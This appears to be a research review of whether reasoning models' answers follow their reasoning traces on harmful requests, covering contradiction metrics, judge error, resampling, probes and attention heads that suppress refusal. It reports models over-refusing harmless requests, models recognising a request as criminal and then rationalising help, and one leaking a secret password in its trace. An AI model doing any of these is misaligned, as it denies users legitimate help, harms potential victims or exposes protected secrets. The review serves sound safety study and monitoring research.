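*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests. GPT-4o split each trace into short segments and labelled them by purpose, such as working out what the user wants, flagging a legal or ethical problem, or providing directly harmful content. A trace's risk density is the share of its tokens in directly harmful segments. Each answer received a risk level from 0 to 3. Models whose traces had a higher risk density tended to give riskier answers, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

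This correlation is calculated from the 19 models' average scores, so it does not show how closely individual answers follow their own traces. It also has large exceptions. Qwen3-0.6B and the full DeepSeek-R1 both had a risk density (the proportion of harmful text in the trace) of about 23 per cent, but their answers had average risk scores of 65 and 23 out of 100, respectively.

Gao and colleagues also have a measure of agreement between trace and answer, which they call trajectory coherence. Each of the *T* segments gets a score *s* that is positive if the segment is unsafe and negative if it is safe, and later segments count for more. The measure then compares the total with the answer's risk level *L*:

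$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\,s_t,\qquad \text{coherence}=1-\left|\,\sigma(R)-\sigma(L-1.5)\,\right|$$

The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Average coherence ranged from 64 per cent for EXAONE-32B to 87 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The measure is suitable for ranking models, but the shortfall from 100 per cent is not the share of responses in which the trace and answer disagree. The answer's term can only lie between 0.18 and 0.82, so even a long, thoroughly safe trace followed by a completely safe answer scores only about 0.82.

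In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) studied recovery directly by giving 1,000 harmful prompts to Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo3-7B and gpt-oss-20B. They scored the harmfulness of each trace and each answer with OpenAI's moderation service, then sorted the responses into five groups by how harmful the trace was. For all four models, most responses fell into the group with the least harmful traces. More harmful traces tended to come with more harmful answers. The prompts come from WildJailbreak, a collection built around attempts to get past safety training, so the result may not hold exactly for ordinary requests.

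This can be reconciled with the DSAR results. In the sample from the 14B distillation, 13 of the 18 contradictions were safe answers that followed unsafe traces. But there were 32 unsafe traces in total, and the other 19 led to unsafe answers. Gemma4-8B, by contrast, gave two unsafe answers on StrongReject and had 18 contradictions, so at least 90 per cent of its unsafe traces ended in safe answers.

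Differences in scoring may also explain part of the contrast. The moderation service rates how harmful a text is, and a trace can use mild language while planning to help with a harmful request. The service might put such a trace in the least harmful group. DSAR would often count the same trace as unsafe because it contains no refusal, provided that Qwen3Guard also flags it.

### Recognising harm and helping anyway

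The models in *Self-Jailbreaking* recognise that a request is harmful and then rationalise helping, even though the user has not tried to manipulate them. One model, asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, wrote in its trace that this was a serious crime. It then supposed, with no basis in the request, that the user might have an innocent professional reason, and produced the plan. In other cases, models treated a request as hypothetical, thought of possible benefits or speculated about legal exceptions.

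The study tested nine open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters on StrongReject. The underlying models gave unsafe answers less than 5 per cent of the time before they were trained in mathematics or coding, while the reasoning versions did so 60 to 95 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, 20 to 60 per cent of those unsafe answers followed a trace with at least one sentence of this self-persuasion. In more than 85 per cent of such traces, the model had recognised that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the models whether each request was safe, the models answered correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time.

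These cases are misses, because the trace ends in a decision to help and the answer follows it. If no sentence in the trace declines the request, DSAR, a contradiction metric, labels both the trace and the answer unsafe and records no disagreement. A model whose traces always justified helping could therefore have a DSAR of zero while giving an unsafe answer to every request.

If the model writes one refusing sentence and then reasons its way to complying, DSAR still counts the trace as safe, so the response looks like an override. This happens because the judge checks each sentence separately for a refusal and ignores their order. To measure overrides, a judge would have to label the conclusion the model had reached by the end of the trace. The researchers also fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, which may have cut off some traces before the model reached a conclusion.

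### Mismatches in safety evaluations

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* found mismatches in up to 26 per cent of transcripts. This figure has little in common with the worst DSAR results, though it is similar in size. The scan covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. Most of the tasks were moral dilemmas and multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation (such as which stage of its development a text might come from), rather than harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 read each transcript and judged whether the reasoning led to the answer.

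On 100 moral dilemmas, the inconsistency rate was about 1 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. On the multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 2 to 26 per cent. Most of the inconsistent transcripts had thin or missing reasoning, and an empty reasoning field counted as an inconsistency. Only reversals, where the reasoning concludes one thing and the answer states another, resemble an override, and the scan found few of them.

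Two examples show why even these results need care. In one, a mission team asked whether to speed up its drilling, although this would probably kill any organisms near the site. In its trace, gpt-oss-120b decided not to give a recommendation and considered adding a general statement about ethics, but its answer was a bare refusal. The scanner flagged this because the answer left out the statement, even though the model declined in both the trace and the answer. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning ended by suggesting that a piece of text came from an evaluation, but it answered that the text came from pretraining. This apparent reversal may not be real, because Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning and the model may have changed its mind again in a step that the summary omitted.

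### How much of the disagreement is judge error

All of these studies use a model to label the traces and answers, and a wrong label on either can create a false contradiction. Zhou and colleagues compared their judges with the majority vote of three people on the 100 responses from the 14B distillation. The paper's main text gives 95 per cent agreement for the judge that looks for refusing sentences, but the appendix gives 93 per cent for traces and 95 per cent for answers. Agreement on the combined category (consistent, or contradictory in one direction or the other) was 92 per cent.

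Suppose that the errors on traces and answers were independent and equally likely for every response. The two labels would then conflict by mistake whenever exactly one of them was wrong:

$$0.07\times0.95+0.05\times0.93\approx0.11$$

Labelling errors alone would make a model that never contradicted itself appear to do so in 11 per cent of its responses. The actual error rate must be lower for some models, since gpt-oss-20B had no contradictions on StrongReject. Plain refusals are easy to label, and errors are more likely in ambiguous responses, which the 14B distillation probably produces more often. But nobody has published the judges' error rate for the other four models. The 2.6 per cent for the Qwen3 8B distillation is eight responses, so eight wrong labels would account for all of it. Rates of 2 or 3 per cent may therefore be entirely due to labelling errors, and the 5.8 per cent for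 Gemma4-8B is not much higher.

The high rates are more reliable. People confirmed 15 of the 18 contradictions that the judges found in the sample and identified five more among the responses that the judges had considered consistent, so they counted at least 20. The number of overrides, where the trace is safe but the answer is unsafe, is much less certain. People confirmed four of the judges' five overrides, but up to seven of the responses on which they disagreed with the judges could also be overrides. By human labels, the sample therefore contains between 4 and 11.

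The results also depend on the judge. Zhou and colleagues had three models look for refusing sentences in the traces that the original Qwen3 8B distillation produced on SafeChain. The three judges found such sentences in 53.8, 56.6 and 61.8 per cent of traces. The main judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, is closely related to gpt-oss-20B, the model with the lowest contradiction rate, so it may be better at recognising refusals written in that model's style.

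Other studies report similar or lower accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 89 per cent of the trace labels in SafeRBench. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, GPT-5 found 93 per cent of the traces that people had marked as containing self-persuasion, and 94 per cent of its flags were correct. The transcript scanner wrongly flagged few transcripts in its validation test but found only 71 per cent of the inconsistent ones. The author had altered more than half of the 60 test transcripts to make them inconsistent. Inconsistency may occur in as few as 1 per cent of real transcripts, so a much larger proportion of the flags there could be false alarms.

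### When harmful text in the trace matters

A safe answer protects users from harmful material only if they can't find the same material in the trace. Anyone who runs an open model can read the whole trace, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues regard a late refusal as a serious failure. R1 had already described several methods for the network attack by the time it declined to help. When a developer shows users only a summary of the trace, or none of it, the trace does much less damage. The remaining risk comes from summaries that repeat too much, parsing errors, and people with access to the stored traces.

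*K2-V2* describes a case in which the model's instructions contained a password that it was to reveal only to a user who already knew it. To check a user's attempt, the model sometimes wrote the real password in its trace, then gave a correct answer that did not disclose it. This is harmless if the trace is hidden, but it reveals the password if the user can see the trace. The K2 Team observed similar problems in several proprietary models.

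Kim and Kumar argue that harmful reasoning can even be useful. A model that considers the worst reading of an ambiguous request may better judge whether the request is harmless, and so refuse fewer harmless requests. They train a small model to reason this way and still answer safely. Their argument depends on the trace staying hidden and on the model reliably giving a safe answer after harmful reasoning, but the four existing models they tested did not reliably do so.

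Harmful text in a trace can make a monitor flag a safe answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, a version of one model with added safety training refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests, but about 37 per cent of its safe responses still had traces containing arguments for helping. A monitor that flagged every such trace would flag more than a third of this model's safe responses to harmful requests. If the monitor only replaces the answer with a standard refusal, this does little harm, because the user would have received a refusal anyway. If a human reviews every flagged response, most of the reviewer's time would go to responses that were already safe.

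## Where in the generation the decision to refuse is made

The rate at which answers disagree with their traces doesn't show when in the generation it is decided whether the model refuses. That timing affects how useful a check at the end of the trace can be. If the decision stays open until the answer begins, a reader of the trace can't reliably predict it. The trace may still predict the answer if the request alone determines the decision, but in that case the reasoning has not made the model any safer.

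### How resampling works

A single response doesn't reliably show what a model will do, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. In *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react to refusals, one prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and complied once.

Resampling measures this variation and helps to show where it comes from:

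1. The model writes several traces for the same request.
2. The researchers fix one trace and sample several answers after it, then do the same with each of the other traces.
3. A judge scores every answer for refusal or compliance.
4. The researchers compare the variation among all the answers with the variation among answers that share a trace.

If the trace determines whether the model refuses, answers that follow the same trace agree, and answers differ only when their traces do. If the trace has no effect, answers that share a trace vary as much as answers that don't.

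The same method can locate the decision within a trace. Researchers keep only the first sentence of the trace and have the model write the rest, along with an answer, several times. They repeat this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The decision is settled once the continuations all lead to the same choice, to refuse or to comply.

### Fixing the whole trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 requests from five public test sets, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For this experiment they added 500 borderline requests, because gpt-oss-20B refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per request. A judge read the request and the answer, but not the trace, and scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help.

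The measure of variation is the standard deviation, written *σ*, which is zero when all scores are equal:

$$\text{spread for the request}=\sigma(s_1,\dots,s_{25}),\qquad \text{spread for a fixed trace}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sigma(\text{the 5 scores after trace } j)$$

In the earlier example with two traces, half of all the answers score 0 and half score 1, so the spread is 0.5, the highest possible value. Among answers that follow the same trace, the spread is 0.

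| Model | Average score | Spread for the request | Spread for a fixed trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Sample size accounts for some of the reduction. A set of five answers often contains no example of a rare outcome, so its spread is zero. If a model complied one time in ten whatever its trace contained, the average spread would still fall by about a third when the sample shrank from 25 answers to 5. For even rarer outcomes, it could fall by more than half. The averages for the first three models are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but the 93 per cent reduction for gpt-oss-20B is too large for sample size alone to explain.

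Individual requests give firmer evidence. In all four models, some requests had a spread close to 0.5 over all answers but close to 0 among answers that followed the same trace. If each answer were a coin toss that ignored the trace, the answers would be unanimous within each of the five traces for only about one request in a million. For these requests, which trace the model generates clearly determines whether it refuses.

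The result for gpt-oss-20B is encouraging for a check at the end of the trace, because the outcome is practically fixed by the time the model finishes thinking. If every answer were either a plain refusal or full compliance, a spread of 0.003 would mean that fewer than one trace in 100 led to mixed answers. More of the spread remains in the two distillations, where the same trace can lead to a refusal in one run and compliance in the next, so a check that approved the trace would allow either outcome.

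However, a low spread doesn't show that the answer follows the trace's conclusion. If a trace concludes that the model should decline and all five answers comply, the spread is also zero. The experiment shows that the trace influences the answer, but it doesn't measure how often the answer overrides the trace's conclusion, because the judge never saw the traces.

### Fixing part of the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the trace where the outcome settles. They selected requests for which the trace clearly mattered, meaning that the spread was at least 0.43 over all answers and at most 0.03 when the trace was held fixed. They drew 32 such requests each for the Llama 8B distillation and gpt-oss-20B, cut the traces after each sentence, and sampled ten continuations from every cut.

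In the distilled model, the variation fell sharply near the start of the trace, often after the first sentence. Nearly identical opening sentences led to opposite outcomes, and a second model distilled from R1 responded to them in broadly the same way. In gpt-oss-20B, the variation fell gradually over the whole trace.

Training may explain the contrast. A distilled model learns to imitate another model's traces, and may reproduce the appearance of deliberation without learning to use it to reach a decision. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20B to reason about written safety rules and rewarded it for the result. But the two models also differ in size, and each was tested on its own set of 32 requests. The examples listed for the distilled model are mostly plain requests for harmful help, such as instructions for identity theft. Those for gpt-oss-20B are more debatable, such as a social media post in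 favour of banning surrogacy. Debatable requests give any model more to consider, which may partly explain why gpt-oss-20B settled on its decisions gradually.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that R1 distillations decide early whether to refuse. The study compared three of these models with ordinary chat models from the same families, tracking an internal signal associated with refusal. While the models read a harmful request, the signal was at a fairly similar level in both groups. At the first generated token, the signal in the reasoning models fell below its level in the chat models.

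Yang and colleagues then made the trace begin with a single safety-related word. Unsafe answers to the StrongReject requests fell from 37 to 4 per cent in the 8B model and from 49 to 20 per cent in the 7B model. The opening of the trace can therefore affect whether the answer is unsafe, as well as predict it. A longer safety phrase in the same place also reduced unsafe answers, but it raised refusals on a set of harmless requests from 5 to 22 per cent in the 8B model and from 13 to 38 per cent in the 7B model.

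When the opening of a trace largely determines whether the model refuses, a long trace gives less protection than its length suggests. In a model that settles early, most of the sentences elaborate on a decision already made, so 40 sentences of careful analysis don't amount to 40 chances to notice a mistake. A safety check can still use the conclusion, but the later sentences may not have corrected a bad start.

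### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In a June 2026 study, Ri and colleagues asked whether one can predict if a model will refuse before it has written any reasoning. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20B on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests, with one response to each. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace. They tested the probe only on responses left out of its training.

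Across the four models, the probe's accuracy, measured as AUROC, was 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen response that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen one that ended in compliance. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

The probe's yes-or-no predictions were right 76 to 88 per cent of the time, averaged over refusals and compliant answers. A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information is in the hidden state rather than the word. Probes at earlier positions found a signal that was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at its end.

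The probe's predictions show that much of the outcome depends on the request, but the trace may still affect it. The hidden state at the first token depends only on the request and that token, so the probe has no information about the rest of the trace. If two runs on the same request open with the same token, the probe must make the same prediction for both, even if one ends in a refusal and the other in compliance.

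A probe can predict refusals well from the requests alone even when the trace determines many of the outcomes. Suppose that the request alone determines the outcome for 60 of 100 requests, with 30 refusals and 30 compliant answers. For the other 40, the trace alone determines the outcome, and refusal and compliance are equally likely. A probe that extracted all the relevant information from the requests would have an AUROC of 0.92 and an average accuracy of 80 per cent. Both figures are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues found.

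To find out whether an early signal causes the outcome, researchers have to change the signal. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, though they studied a model's decision to call a tool, not its decision to refuse. A probe could often read the choice before the model began its reasoning. When the researchers altered that signal, the model's behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

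If refusals work the same way, the reasons in a trace may be justifications for a choice the model had already made. A gate could still use such a trace if the trace matched the action, as it often did in the tool experiment, where altering the signal changed both the trace and the action.

### How much later thinking changes

The probe says nothing about what happens after the first token, so Ri and colleagues also ran a resampling experiment. They sampled eight traces for each request and cut each trace at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the continuation variance is the average over the traces of:

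$$4q(1-q)$$

When half the answers refuse, *q* is 0.5 and the value is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. When 95 per cent refuse, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. It is the same when 5 per cent refuse, because the formula measures how much the answers agree, whether they refuse or comply. If a fair coin decided each of only eight answers, the value would average 0.875 instead of 1, because small samples are often uneven by chance.

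In all four models, the continuation variance was already below 0.2 after the first 20 per cent of the trace, and it fell further when the traces were cut later. Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the thinking mostly completes what the beginning set up. However, an average of 0.19 could arise in different ways. Each shortened trace might lead to one outcome in 95 per cent of its continuations, or about four in five traces might always lead to one outcome while the rest lead to either outcome equally often.

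The earliest cut was 20 per cent of the way through the trace, so the experiment can't show whether the outcome was settled before the trace began or during its first fifth. The result is compatible with the finding that the distilled model's outcomes often depended on the opening sentence.

The formula also compares each answer only with others from the same cut. If all eight answers refused after 20 per cent of the trace and all eight complied after the full trace, the variance would be zero at both points, which would hide the reversal. Such reversals can't be typical, but trace length does have some effect. When Ri and colleagues varied the amount of thinking, longer traces tended to make three of the models more compliant and gpt-oss-20B less so. Forcing the models to think beyond their natural stopping point made little further difference.

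A more detailed experiment looked at points where a trace seems to switch between refusal and compliance. The researchers sampled four traces for each of 500 requests, and three large models labelled every sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Depending on the model that wrote them, 15 to 34 per cent of the traces contained at least one switch.

Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from the point before each switch and 100 from the point after. They found no statistically significant effect on the answers for 71 to 92 per cent of the switches. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95 per cent of the answers already agreed. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction its words indicated 87 to 98 per cent of the time.

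When a model changes its stance more often, each change isn't necessarily more likely to affect the outcome. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 switches per trace, and about one in twelve of them had a significant effect. gpt-oss-20B averaged only 0.32, but more than a quarter of its switches had a significant effect. That larger share agrees with the finding that outcomes in gpt-oss-20B settle over the course of the trace, at least for some requests.

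"No significant effect" can also mean that an effect was too small to detect. With 100 answers in each group, a rise in refusals from 50 to 60 per cent would usually not be significant on a standard test. The labels are also broad, because a sentence that only raises a safety concern counts as leaning towards refusal.

These switches still matter for designing a check, because a trace can turn towards refusal in its wording while nearly all of its possible answers still comply. If that turn is a real decision to decline, a compliant answer is an override. Ri and colleagues don't report how many of the ineffective switches ran in this direction, so their figures can't be used to estimate the override rate.

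### Turning thinking on and off

In the earlier comparison of thinking on and off, 70 to 97 per cent of requests kept the same majority outcome, and no model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The majority outcome can stay the same even when the refusal rate changes, for example from 100 to 60 per cent, so Ri and colleagues repeated the analysis and counted any change in that rate. The pattern remained, apart from a mild exception in Phi-4-Reasoning. Most of the safety methods they tested showed the same trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal.

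Models sometimes still reason with thinking turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,060 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, compared with 11,390 with thinking on. Some of the reasoning had moved into the answer. If the same happens with borderline requests, comparing the two settings understates the effect of reasoning.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect:

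- *SafeChain* (2025), the paper behind the safety training data of that name, found R1 models safer with no thinking, with shortened thinking and with lengthened thinking than with their default thinking.
- *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that cutting the trace short raised refusals in poorly aligned models.
- Gao and colleagues found that thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier, mid-sized ones safer and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier again.

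In one of these studies, both removing and extending the trace made R1 models safer, so the amount of thinking can't be the most important factor.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests and answer without a separate trace. It covers 18 models, including five matched pairs. Each of the three runs used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound sensitive. The paper scores models on calibration, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

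| Reasoning model | Instruction-tuned model | Calibration, reasoning | Calibration, instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.36 |

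Only DeepSeek R1 did clearly better than its partner. The differences for QwQ and Gemini are too small to establish with a test of this size. The score needs both harmful and harmless requests because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but it also refused 49 per cent of the harmless ones.

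These pairs differ in training and sometimes in size, as well as in thinking. The Qwen3 pair is the closest match because both versions share a base model. The instruction-tuned version correctly handled 6.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 15.3 points more of the harmless ones than the thinking version. In 79 per cent of its mistakes, the thinking version had first weighed both sides in its trace.

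Across all the reasoning models, traces that weighed both sides led to the right outcome for 81 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests. Traces that assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious did so for 97 per cent of harmless requests but only 61 per cent of harmful ones. A harmful request is therefore more likely to get an unsafe answer when the trace treats the decision as obvious than when it weighs both sides. A gate that acts only on a refusal will often miss these cases, because a model that treats a harmful request as plainly acceptable is unlikely to write one.

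The same paper tried to isolate the effect of thinking by telling seven reasoning models to answer directly. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Calibration fell from 0.45 to 0.22 in o4-mini and hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper takes the fall as a sign that o4-mini depends on its thinking. However, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini kept reasoning, and their calibration still fell by 0.31 and 0.28. The instruction evidently worsened calibration in these models even without stopping their reasoning, which could explain the result for o4-mini as well.

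### Reconciling the two resampling studies

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences refusal, while Ri and colleagues describe the trace as largely a rationalisation after the fact. Their results conflict less than these conclusions do. Both studies included Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

A model's refusal may be predictable from the request and still depend on the reasoning trace, just as a judge's verdict in a clear case may be predictable from the charge sheet and still depend on the hearing. For example, a model asked to help steal passwords may predictably refuse, but reach that refusal through its trace. Resampling the trace can't rule this out when every sample leads to a refusal.

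The choice of requests also matters. Ri and colleagues drew 2,000 of their 2,500 harmful requests from a set worded to get past safety training, and experts wrote the other 500 to be similarly difficult. Disguised wording may push a model towards compliance before it starts to think, so their figures may not apply to plainly worded requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues used more ordinary requests, but their sentence-by-sentence experiment includes only those for which the trace made a large difference. They required their selection rule to yield at least 32 of the 2,446 requests, or about 1.3 per cent. The experiment therefore shows at what point the outcome is settled when the trace decides it, but not how often the trace decides it.

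An early decision can also be correct. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on safety examples with different amounts of reasoning. Longer reasoning tended to list other possible motives for the request, but this rarely changed the decision, and short reasoning worked about as well. Examples with no reasoning either failed to make the models safer or damaged their reasoning ability. A little reasoning seems to be enough for most clear requests. Deciding early is more worrying when a request is ambiguous, or when the model has started to comply with a harmful one.

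If the model correctly decides to refuse early in the trace, a check at the end has a clear decision to read, and the only drawback of waiting is the computation spent on the remaining thinking. If the model decides early to comply with an unsafe request, the trace will often contain no refusal, and a gate that acts only on traces that contain a refusal will let the unsafe answer through. Checking later in the trace would not help much if the model seldom reverses its decision.

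Both studies tested only open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters in the main experiments. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) provides a little evidence from commercial models. It compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and the rate at which each model declined in its own voice changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. This small net change could still hide many requests that switched in opposite directions, and it doesn't show when the model decided. To find that out, researchers would have to fix parts of the trace and resample, which Anthropic and OpenAI customers can't readily do because they can't fully read the trace.

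## What happens inside the model at the end of thinking

Resampling uses only the text a model produces. With an open model, researchers can also examine the hidden states as the model closes its trace and begins its answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that some models carry a strong internal signal of refusal through most of the trace and lose it at the closing delimiter. If that signal is a decision to refuse, these models reach the right decision and then drop it within a few tokens. Someone reading the trace would not see the change.

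### The refusal probe

The signal is the output of a linear probe. For the hidden state *h* at token *j*, the probe calculates a refusal score:

$$\text{refusal score}_j=\sigma(W^\top h_j+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*W* contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the results and *b*. The function *σ* converts the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving a score of 0.5.

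The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, half refusals and half helpful answers. The refusals were responses to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. A response counted as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in the first 32 tokens. The helpful answers came from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. Each example consisted of the request, the trace and the closing template (the end tag and its surrounding line breaks). The probe received only the last layer's hidden state at the final token of that template, immediately before the answer.

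The probe was right more than 95 per cent of the time on examples left out of training. It also did well on JailbreakBench, a different set of harmful requests. A score of 0.85 means that a hidden state closely resembles those that came before refusals in the training data. It doesn't mean that the model would refuse in 85 of 100 samples, because only resampling can measure how often the model refuses.

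### A drop at the closing tokens

The researchers then applied the probe to every token from the start of the request to the end of the trace. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the probe's score rose gradually, levelled off during the trace and fell abruptly at the closing template. The fall was larger in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which had better safety results, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose as they finished thinking.

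In a hypothetical example, a poorly aligned model receives the request for an email that would trick bank customers. Halfway through the trace, the probe's total is 1.73, which gives a score of 0.85. At the last closing token, the total is −1.39 and the score is 0.20. The probe's estimated odds of refusal have fallen from nearly six to one in favour to four to one against. The score has dropped by 0.65, and the researchers also use the size of this drop to select examples for safety training.

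An average over many requests can hide a mixture of high and low scores, as in the resampling studies. A final average of 0.20 might mean that a fifth of the requests still scored close to 1.

The closing tokens can't be the whole cause of the drop, because it also depends on the preceding thinking. Cutting traces short, which raised refusals in these models, also made the drop smaller.

### Tracing the drop to attention heads

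Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own way of choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. The closing tokens are nearly identical in every response, so any difference between responses at that point must come from the earlier text. Attention heads bring in that information, so the researchers looked for the cause of the drop in the heads.

They measured each head's contribution separately. At the closing position, they took the output of one head, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and calculated what the one head alone would add to the hidden state. They then gave that addition, Δ*h*, to the probe and left out *σ*, so that the result was a plain total instead of a probability:

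$$s=W^\top\Delta h+b$$

Most heads made little difference, but a small number, mainly in the deeper layers, pushed the total strongly towards compliance. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

In the invented example, suppose three such heads lower the total by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6. Without them, the total at the closing token would be 1.31 instead of −1.39, and the score would rise from 0.20 to 0.79. This arithmetic assumes the rest of the network stays the same. In a real model, removing the heads would change the input to every later layer, and those layers might respond to the change, so the researchers also suppressed the heads while the model ran and looked at its answers.

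Suppressing about 3 per cent of the attention heads cut the share of harmful outputs to below 10 per cent. In the paper's training experiments, the unmodified 7B and 8B distillations of R1 gave harmful answers to 31 and 32 per cent of the JailbreakBench requests. The 8B model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 3 per cent would be about 31 heads. Suppressing 10 per cent of them more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers didn't generate answers at that level because the model's output can break down when too many heads are suppressed.

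That risk also affects how to interpret the lower figure, since an incoherent answer counts as harmless. The researchers rescaled the outputs to prevent a breakdown. They tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the altered models also refused harmless ones more often.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* gives several caveats of its own:

- A model can store several features in overlapping form, so suppressing a head may affect abilities that have nothing to do with refusal.
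- Models can partly repair themselves when a component is missing, which makes it harder to tell how much that component normally contributes.
- The analysis concentrates on attention heads and leaves other parts of the network largely unexamined, as well as interactions between layers.

The experiment is still good evidence that the hidden state at the closing tokens affects the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model had intended to refuse until then.

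### What the score measures inside a trace

The probe was trained at only one position, the last closing token. Its low score there is what one would expect from a model that is about to comply, because the first token of the answer is computed from that position. The claim that the model loses a refusal therefore rests mostly on the high scores inside the trace, where the probe is least reliable because it was not trained there.

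In the training examples, every refusal followed a harmful request and every helpful answer followed a harmless one, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting dangerous subject matter rather than refusal. The 8B distillation's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, far more than the 256 examples, so many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. Testing the probe on more harmful requests that the model refuses would not reveal this problem. A probe that detects subject matter might give a high score whenever the model discussed bank fraud, including when it was planning the email.

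Some of the paper's results are evidence against the simplest version of this objection, which is that the score falls only because the probe moves from ordinary text to template tokens. The score dropped on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, although both end with the same template. It also did not drop at the end of thinking in models with better safety results. Scores on harmless requests may be too low throughout to fall much, but the difference between models is harder to explain by position alone.

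Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, used two measures to separate harm from refusal in Qwen3-4B. The first was based on the average difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. The second used only harmful requests and compared those the model refused with those it answered.

Harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly distinguishable throughout, whether thinking was on or off. The signals for refusal and compliance overlapped inside the trace when thinking was on, but when it was off they separated in the later layers, at the marker that ends the user's message and within the empty thinking block. So in this model, a clear sign that a request was harmful could persist through the trace without a clear sign that the model would refuse.

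Yan and colleagues averaged over many tokens in each trace, which could hide a signal that appears at only a few of them. They also tested only one small model, from a family in which the drop is weak or absent. The first-token probe described earlier predicted refusals well, so hidden states early in the trace do contain some information about the outcome.

The traces also suggest that the high scores mostly reflect recognition of harm. Models can call a request criminal and then reason their way to complying. If a model complies in nearly every continuation from some point in a trace, it makes little sense to say that it intends to refuse at that point, even if the score is high.

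The score at the closing token may also have a narrower meaning. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe in a late layer of Qwen3-1.7B that detects when the model declines a question for lack of knowledge. When the researchers translated the probe's weights into vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the word "as". Nearly all of these refusals opened with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff that begins with "as", so the probe had largely learned to detect that opening.

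The refusal probe also uses a late layer, and its training labels were based on stock phrases near the start of the answer. At the closing token, it may partly detect that "I'm sorry" is coming next. If so, it would predict ordinary refusals well but might miss one that opened differently, and it would reveal little about how the model reached its decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that a single direction in the hidden states captures refusal less cleanly in reasoning models than in older chat models. A probe trained on hidden states from within the traces, using only harmful requests, would better test whether a refusal is present before the closing tokens.

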